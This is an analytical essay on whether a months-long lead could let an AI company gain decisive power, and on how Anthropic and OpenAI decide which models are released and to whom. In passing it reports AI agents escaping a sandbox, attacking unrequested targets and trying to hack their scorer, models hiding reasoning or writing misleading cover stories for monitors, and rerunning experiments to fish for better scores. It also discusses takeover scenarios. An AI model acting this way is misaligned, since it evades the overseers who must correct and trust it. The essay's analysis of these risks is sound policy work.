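Public remarks are weak evidence of what a leader would do with great power, because a chief executive who wanted to rule the world would probably say much the same thing in an interview as one who sincerely opposed the idea. Altman and Amodei were competing for customers, staff and investors, and Anthropic had begun selling its shares to the public less than a week before Amodei's post. Both also had a political reason to sound democratic. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of giving decisions to AI, because they fear it feeds a public backlash.

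Leaked remarks are somewhat better evidence, since the speaker has less reason to perform for the public. But leaders may also perform for their employees, and Altman must have known that a company-wide address might reach a journalist. The leaker also chooses which remarks to repeat. The report of the three endgames is most informative where Altman's words were inconvenient for him, as when he admitted that OpenAI could not risk falling behind while it waited for the international cooperation he preferred.

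Careful readers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz thinks it matches Amodei's earlier public statements. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's safety policy, which he doubts the company fully approved. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. If that is roughly right, Anthropic's staff are more likely to hold this view, but the estimate is weak evidence about Amodei himself.

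A leader's conduct reveals more when it means giving something up. After firing Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's board offered his job to Amodei and discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined both, according to 新智元, which cites a Reuters report based on two people with knowledge of the approach. Someone set on controlling AGI would have had good reason to accept, since he would have led two of the world's foremost laboratories. But OpenAI was in turmoil, and a cautious executive might have refused for that reason alone.

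OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is also evidence of restraint. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It suggests that they will sometimes put safety ahead of speed, but because OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and resume, it doesn't show that they would let anyone else make that choice.

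Other conduct suggests the opposite. 龙 reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had improperly shared information with outside organisations, and that some of their colleagues privately questioned the company's commitment to safety as a result. The three may have broken a reasonable rule protecting company secrets. But employees who speak to outsiders are one of the few ways the public could learn that a leading company was escaping control, so how concerning the dismissals are depends largely on what the three shared and with whom.

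The most convincing evidence would be a leader giving up power before anyone forced him to. Amodei's proposal for a law that would let the government halt dangerous training is a step in this direction, although it binds nobody until Congress passes it. A company could go further on its own by signing a contract that let an outside body block a release, and then obeying a decision it thought was wrong, even when that meant losing the lead. Altman told his staff that OpenAI would have to decide within the next year which of the three paths to push for. If he chooses the inspectorate, he could show that he means it by letting outsiders with veto power inspect OpenAI without waiting for its rivals to agree.

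## Whether a lead of months can become a decisive advantage

In one of the endgames Altman described to his staff, a single company deprives every other developer of computing power. This scenario assumes that the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement would be far enough ahead to do so. Judging by their released models, today's leading developers are only weeks or months apart. Whether such a short lead could be enough depends on how fast research goes, whether each advance speeds up the next, and how quickly rivals can copy the results.

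Bostrom's answer depended on the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, another chapter summary for Grace's reading group, says he defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. A leader three months ahead of its nearest rival would complete a two-day takeoff before the rival had begun its own. In a 20-year takeoff, the rival would have time to hire the leader's staff, steal its secrets or find another route. The outcome is harder to predict in a moderate takeoff, which Pimpale expects, because the takeoff may not last much longer than the lead.

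Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which an AI does most of the work of improving itself. Grace commented that before this point most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the AI. If so, a leader would probably reach the crossover with rivals close behind, and any decisive gap would have to open afterwards.

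### How months turn into years

A lead of months could grow into years' worth of progress if AI speeds up the leader's research first. To use invented numbers, suppose a company is three months ahead when its model becomes good enough to make its research run ten times faster. In the three months before its rival reaches the same point, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in 2.5 years at the old speed. The rival then speeds up too but stays three months behind, which now means it is behind by 2.5 years of progress at the old speed. A gradual speed-up would eventually produce the same gap if the rival went through each stage three months later and learned nothing from the leader.

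In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even gradual progress could give one project a decisive advantage. He restated the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead would probably have been enough to take over the world during and after that revolution, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough with AI. Leads of that length are fairly common, and a company can guard its ideas more easily than a whole economy can.

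Kokotajlo then withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 30 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 10 a year, the company is three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months, and the company would need 300 to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo compares two developers to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. The gap in seconds shrinks sharply if most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, which corresponds to the leader getting 90% of its new ideas from public research.

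A reader asked whether a decisive advantage would depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and he had no data to settle the question. He kept the part of his original conclusion that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to gain a decisive advantage.

### When a gap widens and when it closes

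The eventual gap between two developers depends on how much their existing ability helps them make the next advance. In the table below, again with invented numbers, the leader starts with an ability of 1.1 and the rival with 1.0. Here x is a developer's ability and dx/dt is how fast it is growing.

| How ability grows | Leader at t = 0.9 | Rival at t = 0.9 | Leader's ability as a multiple of the rival's | How far behind the rival is in time |
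| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At a steady speed (dx/dt = 1) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.05 | 0.100 |
| In proportion to ability (dx/dt = x) | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| In proportion to its square (dx/dt = x²) | 110 | 10 | 11 | 0.091 |

In the middle row, both developers grow exponentially at the same rate, so the leader stays 10% better. In the bottom row, doubling a developer's ability makes its progress four times as fast. A developer that starts with ability a has ability a/(1 − at) at time t. At t = 0.9, the leader, which started at 1.1, has reached 1.1/0.01 = 110, and the rival, which started at 1, has reached 1/0.1 = 10.

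The rival's delay is nearly the same in all three rows and constant within each. If one unit of time is 33 months, the rival in the bottom row starts exactly three months behind and is still exactly three months behind at the end, when the leader is eleven times as capable. A steady three-month lead could therefore be a trivial advantage or an enormous one. The leader in the bottom row would also have to use its advantage quickly, since the rival reaches the leader's level of 110 three months later. The equation cannot hold for long, because it takes the leader to infinity at t = 0.91, and real research would run short of chips or good ideas first.

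None of these developers learns from the other. To include copying, suppose that the leader makes ten years of old-pace progress each year and the rival makes one, but the rival also copies part of the remaining gap. If it copies at a rate of k per year, the gap grows by nine years of progress a year and shrinks by k times its own size, so it settles at 9/k years. If a typical idea stays secret for about a month, k is 12 and the gap settles at 0.75 years of old-pace progress. If it stays secret for about six months, k is 2 and the gap settles at 4.5 years. The leader would cover the smaller gap in about four weeks and the larger one in about five and a half months.

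Copying by rivals keeps the leader's advantage from growing without limit, even when the leader does ten times as much research as they do. But a leader that keeps its secrets six times as long will end up six times as far ahead.

### The gaps between released models

Most of the public evidence compares open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when it came out a month earlier, so the figure depends on the date of measurement. Several earlier flagships were between two and six months behind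 at launch, with no obvious trend.

Other measures give longer or shorter delays:

- The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capability.
- In cybersecurity the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind, as Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones.

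The last result suggests that some developers do well on public tests partly by preparing for them. If so, the headline figures understate how far behind they are.

How much a lead of months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open technology, estimated that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. The longest tasks that closed models can manage have been doubling in length about every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to one month and the delay stayed the same, they would handle tasks about 21 times as long. A few months can already make a large difference on a particular task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six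 months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

For a company hoping to dominate, the gap between closed developers matters more, and it is often smaller. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google close behind on 166 points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 by 11 November. Anthropic went from sharing first place to holding it alone in under three weeks, and a rival's next release may close the gap again.

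These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leader holds its best model back for six months while its rivals release theirs immediately, its real lead is six months longer than the public one. The real lead is shorter than the public one if the rivals hold their models back for longer than the leader does.

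It's also impossible to tell from the delay alone how much of the catching up is copying. In the copying model, a rival could stay three months behind by doing half as much research as the leader if k were 2, or by doing as much research as the leader and copying nothing. If the leader became more secretive, only the rival that relied on copying would fall further behind.

Ideas are easier to copy than computing power, because engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and only about 10% to China, yet the best Chinese model is only about three months behind. Copied ideas may partly explain why the gap is so small. In that case, the followers' shortage of chips would set them back much more if ideas stopped leaking.

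### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The best evidence on the speed of research comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating the company's research. The team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

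METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates progress at 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. The team adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. A three-month lead is worth six months of old-pace progress at twice the old pace, about four months at 1.4 times, and less than nine months even at 2.9 times. These are all far less than the 2.5 years that a tenfold speed-up would give.

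However, speeds could rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra, whose colleagues at METR wrote the assessment, also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in its share prospectus only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

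A single doubling of research speed does not show that the acceleration compounds. If AI took over half of a laboratory's work and did it instantly, research would go twice as fast and get no faster until AI could do some of the other half. To make research ten times faster, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly, including the work that now takes up people's time in choosing experiments and waiting for results.

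AI still does badly on some of that remaining work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of AI-chip time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably been exposed to the paper describing the human method did better, but still fell short of the original result. A laboratory that relied on such work would need people to check all of it. But Owen and Bye tested only one invention, so a single success by a newer model would considerably change this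 assessment.

METR's evidence suggests that AI is making AI research faster, but nobody has shown that each gain leads to a larger gain. The growth could resemble the middle row of the table or, for a while, the bottom row.

### When an economic lead lasts

A developer might also come to dominate without a sudden leap, by growing richer faster than everyone else. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing groups of countries to find out when a first mover's gains last. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that widens by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. Under this definition, a country 10% richer than its rival might have a decisive advantage, even though a country three times as rich would not if its lead were shrinking.

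The model tracks the gaps between the two sides in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Both bring in income that pays for more hardware. But ideas spread to the follower, and investment takes time to adjust.

Without the terms for hardware and outside influences, two of Sytsma's equations are, in simplified notation, dx/dt = ax + bz and dz/dt = cx + dz, where x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use. The numbers a and d are negative if each gap tends to close by itself, and b and c measure how much each gap adds to the other. Suppose copying closes 20% of each gap every year, but each gap also adds 30% of its size to the other. Two equal gaps would then widen by 10% a year. If each added only 10%, both would shrink by 10% a year. A first mover's gains can therefore last even as its technology spreads,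 if quality and use reinforce each other strongly enough.

A chip shortage can hurt either the leader or the follower. It slows the leader at first, because the leader doesn't have enough chips to make full use of its better AI. But if the leader can use its profits to buy new capacity faster than the follower can build it, the shortage becomes a barrier to the follower.

Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's with the gap still widening. According to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, this happened in between 40% and 60% of the runs, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment adjusted. In 96% of those cases, better AI directly accelerated further AI progress. The leader reached this position without such acceleration in only 82 of the 4,000 runs,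 mostly by reinvesting its income in hardware. The median time was about 14.5 years without self-accelerating AI and about 10 years with it, though some runs with it took only three.

These percentages depend on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. In the model, AGI works reliably and can fully replace human labour, and there are no third countries or alliances. Sytsma points out that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded, and a forecaster who expected a lead in AI to erode in the same way would put the chance much lower.

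The framework fits companies less well than countries. Much of the benefit of a company's AI goes to its customers, and much of its income to suppliers and tax authorities, so its lead would compound more slowly. A government would also have years to notice. In the simulations, a follower that slowed the leader's research and restricted its ability to expand prevented the decisive outcome in over 90% of the hardware-driven cases, even when it waited until the leader was five times as rich. The same response worked in only 12% of cases with self-accelerating AI, so a government that waited to see which kind of lead it faced could act too late.

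### From better models to power over others

A company with a better model could impose its will only by turning its lead into weapons, factories, money or other people's consent, and each of these takes a different amount of time.

*The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner was writing about states, and he also valued a lead because it gives developers time to be careful. These two uses of a lead compete, because a company that uses a three-month lead for safety tests can't use the same months to get further ahead.

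For any weapon, Pimpale asks what materials it needs and how long an attacker would have to control the AI before the attack could succeed. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a biological one needs a laboratory. A new weapon may also need physical experiments and may fail the first time it is used in battle. Even if it works, a country that can still launch a few nuclear missiles in return can do enough damage to make the attack not worthwhile. The attacker would have to destroy every missile, including those on submarines, prevent anyone from ordering a launch, or find a way to survive the response. An AI could design such an attack quickly, but a company would still have to build the means of carrying it out while its own government watched.

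Cyberweapons need little besides computers, so they suit a company better. But the followers have them too. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that trails the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users. The leader would therefore not be the only one able to attack, though this does not show that a follower could defend itself against the leader.

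A lead in research matters less when using it requires building factories. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company with a superb private model, designs a new military drone and needs a year to build the factory. A rival three months behind finishes its own factory three months later. If AI has not sped up construction, Larkfield's lead gives it only three months of production instead of 2.5 years of progress. Everyone else has also had a year to notice the factory being built. If robots could build factories ten times faster, a lead in research would be much more dangerous.

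Gaining a decisive advantage through wealth would take even longer. A company that earned 0.5% of world output would have to grow about 200-fold relative to everyone else to earn as much as the rest of the world combined. If it doubled in relative size every year, this would take between seven and eight years. In a comment on Grace's summary, Christiano thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious consequences. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became by far the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might hold 90% of them at the new prices. He thought such a sudden change was unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

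Consent may be the quickest route because it uses institutions that already exist. Kokotajlo imagines a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", all helped by better technology, rather than fighting a war against it. He usually assumes that AIs have already taken over the corporation. He reports that Christiano found a decisive advantage plausible for a major nation but not for a company, and replies that small groups often gain control of large ones. In the discussion of Grace's summary, several readers argued over the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men brought down large empires. Sceptics pointed out that disease killed many of the defenders and that local rebels joined the invaders. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have local allies too.

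The Spanish example shows that a small group with better technology can gain power by exploiting other people's quarrels, without overpowering everyone. But it also shows how much the group depends on those people, who could have refused to help. A company that wanted control over a government would similarly need officials to rely on its advice, accept its money or see it as an ally against somebody worse. Officials can do all of that when the company's technical lead is only a few months, and a longer lead would make its help harder to refuse.

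A lead of months is unlikely to let a company defeat governments unless AI speeds up research far beyond today's pace and the company can act before rivals catch up or its government steps in. Such a lead could more easily help a company gain influence over a government that already has an army.

### What measurements would settle it

Better measurements could resolve much of this disagreement. The most useful would be the date when each developer's best model, released or not, first reached a given level on the same private tests. The gap between these dates would be the real lead in time. Dates for several levels would also show whether the leader was making more progress in each month of its lead.

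Evaluators would also have to measure whether the acceleration compounds. They could give successive models the same unsolved research problems and the same computing power, and record how much each one sped up the work. If research went from twice the old pace to four times and then eight times in successive half-years, a steady three-month lead would grow from six months to two years of progress at the old pace. If the acceleration levelled off at two or three times the old pace, the lead would equal six to nine months of such progress. These tests are hard to design, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Ho proposes a new way to track how much of the research AI has taken over in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*.

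How quickly developers copy each other's discoveries is probably the easiest factor to neglect. Developers could tell an evaluator in confidence when they made each discovery and when they began using ideas that a rival had found first. A typical delay of a month would be reassuring, but a delay that grew from two months to six would be worrying even if public models stayed equally close. To judge whether a lead in AI could become power, officials would need to know how long it takes to turn an AI's design into a working weapon or factory, and how many essential government services depend on one developer.

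Much of this information is confidential. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing everything would help rivals catch up, which might prevent one company from dominating but would also speed up the race. A government could ask to see the figures privately, but it would then have to decide what to do if the lead was growing.

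## Who decides which models are released, and to whom

A lead of a few months may be too short for a company to overpower a government, but it lets the company decide who gets a new capability first. For each model, the company chooses whether to release it, which customers can use it, what it will refuse to do for them, and how long the company's own staff will use it before anyone else can.

Some of these choices resemble public policy. In October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had turned away firms under Chinese control, and that its biological safeguards were strict enough for biologists to joke about them. Rivals sometimes cite those safeguards as a reason to buy their models instead. Because a biologist who finds Claude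 too cautious can switch to a rival, there is a limit to how much any one developer can forbid, but that limit disappears when only one company has the capability.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic appears to have been in that position for part of 2026. It says *Project Glasswing* gives the people who defend critical software "a head start" with Claude Mythos Preview, which was then its newest model.

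Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model could do this without human help and better than all but the most skilled security researchers (Quartz, 2026). By the launch of Project Glasswing on 7 April, it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

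The safety reason for restricting the model is that attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. If a browser maker finds a flaw first and users install the fix, attackers can no longer use it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, many attackers will exploit flaws before defenders can write, test and distribute fixes. Willison expected such capabilities to spread before long, so the head start was useful only if defenders acted quickly.

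Anthropic began with about 50 organisations and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Via Satellite's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing for Cybersecurity* (2026) names eleven of its partners: the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; Apple; Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software.

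In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet the company's conditions. Anthropic had worked with its existing partners, open-source developers and the US government before expanding. The announcement also reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody fixes it, so the number fixed would be a better measure of the benefit.

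On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but an older, weaker model answered when a user asked about certain sensitive topics chosen by Anthropic. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes for harmless requests. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

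The government has since had both models pulled for a time, as Gangwar (2026) recounts in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*. Access to the Mythos line now requires an application. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through its verification programmes, while Fable 5.2 is available to all users.

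There is a good case that this was stewardship. Anthropic gave a valuable model to defenders, including its competitor Google, and paid for much of their use. It released most of the model to everyone once it had stronger safeguards. Amodei said that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February, and that by waiting until June to release them generally, "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

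But the company mainly gave up a lead in sales. Its own staff could presumably use the model throughout those four months, while most rival developers could not buy access to it. If the model was useful for AI research, withholding it may have helped Anthropic stay ahead.

The choice of partners also gave some companies an advantage over others. Competitors of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could not use Mythos unless they were among the partners Anthropic didn't name at the launch. A bank outside the project would benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixed widely used software, but it could not scan its own code with Mythos as JPMorganChase could. Anthropic was also choosing among its own investors, customers and competitors. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are all investors in Anthropic, though any sensible list would probably include them because so much of the world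 runs on their products.

Anthropic came closest to passing the first of the three tests of accountability, whether outsiders can find out what a company is doing. It published a 244-page model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never done this before for a model it was not selling. But the card appeared about two months after Anthropic first had such a model. Amodei conceded in September that in the company's model cards and risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The writer Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that even a long document may be incomplete.

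Anthropic did much worse on the second test. It gave its reasons in public, but a hospital that it left out of Glasswing could ask why and had no right to an answer. The third test is whether outsiders can stop or penalise the company. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported the day after the launch that it had gone ahead without public comment from the Trump administration. The later withdrawals showed that the government could stop a release, but Anthropic kept the more precise power of choosing who gets the model.

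### Models that stay inside the company

The public at least knew that Mythos Preview existed. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies also have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

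The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models. In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program scoring them. So a model can affect people outside the company before its release.

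Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because it feared that criminals would misuse the model, but the employees who spoke to Mills fear that the models themselves will escape control. Training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model gets better at cheating on them. The most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

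Keeping a model inside the company does a lot to prevent misuse by outsiders but much less to prevent a loss of control, because staff still give the model work, often with access to private code. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar point about misaligned models, those that pursue unintended aims. It argues that internal use is more likely than outside use to cause a catastrophe when the misalignment is of a kind Anthropic knows about or appears only in particular situations. So if a company says it cannot control a model well enough to release it, its own researchers also have reason to stop using it, or at least to use it much less.

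Some people think the top companies should keep their best models to themselves and sell products made with them, in fields such as business, science and mathematics. This could be safer than selling the models. If a model can fool the experts who built it, giving it to millions of people would create many more chances for something to go wrong. Customers could still get many of the benefits.

But they could no longer decide what the model works on. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company that keeps its best model for its own use, could use it to develop either a malaria vaccine or a better way to trade shares. Doctors in a country with malaria could not set the model to work on the vaccine themselves. They would have to persuade Larkfield to do it, and Larkfield might reasonably expect to earn more from trading shares.

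Outsiders learn about internal models mainly through leaks, accidents and achievements the companies choose to announce. Anthropic's *Risk Report* discusses unreleased models and the company's review before internal deployment, but the published version is redacted. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered Mills's questions voluntarily. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so harmed the company. Customers have less power to penalise a company over an internal model because they can't boycott a product that isn't on sale.

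### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei described limits that Anthropic had placed on itself as well as on its customers. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

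Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also delayed full internal deployment of one model, limiting its use while staff strengthened monitoring and controls.

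Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei would like a law to set this period at 60 to 90 days initially. The wait is unusual because, unlike a restricted release, it keeps the company from using its own best model to build the next one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these limits would buy. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, it puts the effect of the pretraining delay at only two to three days. The estimates for a waiting period are longer, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach broadly similar results:

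| Limit | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
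| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and the waiting-period figures assume the wait continues throughout the takeoff. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their results are not independent confirmation.

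A waiting period delays research by less than its full length because the researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 25% faster. In a 14-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new model, so it loses 2.8 days. Over ten such models, it would lose 28 days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose seven days per wait, so the rule causes longer delays as AI contributes more to the work.

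Smaller-scale research also continues during the pretraining delay. Amodei wrote that this would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", but Lifland's estimate implies that it would make up more than 90% by the time dangerous capabilities arrived. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but a small correction would not reconcile his estimate with Amodei's statement.

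Even so, two or three days is a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile. Its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and 100 skilled people might achieve a good deal in six weeks. The delay could also set Anthropic back against its competitors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would risk losing nearly half its lead.

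Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. If there were six more generations of Claude before Anthropic lost the ability to stop its AI, and no progress took place during the waits, they would delay that point by 84 days in total. Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do, and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless rivals must do the same. Amodei's fear of handing the lead to a less careful developer partly answers this, but it explains why the wait should be short better than why it should be 14 days.

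Outsiders would find it hard to check any of this. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader there wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Shareholders could also sue if Amodei had misled them. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. It also calls the pause an experiment, so it could abandon the pause without breaking a promise. Amodei has at least explained his reasons at length, without being required to.

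### Telling stewardship from advantage

A company that withholds a model to protect the public may behave for months just like one that withholds it to stay ahead. Their behavior differs when safety conflicts with competitive advantage, so the most useful evidence is a commitment that would require little sacrifice from a careful company but a large one from a company that mainly wanted to win.

Published criteria would help outsiders notice when a company made an exception for itself or its friends. Before testing a model, a developer could announce what result would lead it to restrict access and what an organisation would have to show to get it. An organisation that met the conditions and was still turned away could then cite the published rule. The application process for Mythos 5.2 improves on waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still judges the applications.

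A national cybersecurity agency could also choose the recipients. It might rank organisations by how many people depend on their software, and the developer would supply the model to those at the top. This would remove the awkwardness of Anthropic choosing its own investors as recipients. But officials could then hand out valuable access as a favour, so the agency would need to publish its reasons too.

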